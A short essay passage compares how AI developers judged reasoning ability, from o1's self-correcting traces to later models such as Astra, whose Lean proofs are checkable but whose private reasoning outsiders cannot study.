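The o1 team had two signals: a mathematics score that beat those of its special-purpose systems, and traces in which the model went back to correct itself. The Olympiad result is the closest parallel, since it also combined a high score from general methods with a habit that earlier models had lacked. Brown took part in both projects. Like "Wait, this is wrong" for Lightman, "No answer" was a short piece of text that suggested the model was keeping track of its own work. Neither team published a count of how often such text was justified.

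For Mythos Preview and Astra, developers relied more on what the models accomplished. A working attack or a proof in Lean is far better evidence of ability than a trace that looks thoughtful, because it counts whether or not the model accurately describes how it got there. For the same reason, it reveals little about the process. OpenAI released Astra's account of how it developed each of the ten proofs, which Willison says the model reconstructed from reasoning traces that OpenAI kept private. In 2024, outsiders could at least read a few of o1's original traces.

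Outsiders can check these models' achievements better than they could check o1's, but they have less chance to study the behaviour that produced them. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Astra solves harder problems because it corrects itself more effectively, knows more mathematics, or makes fewer mistakes to begin with.
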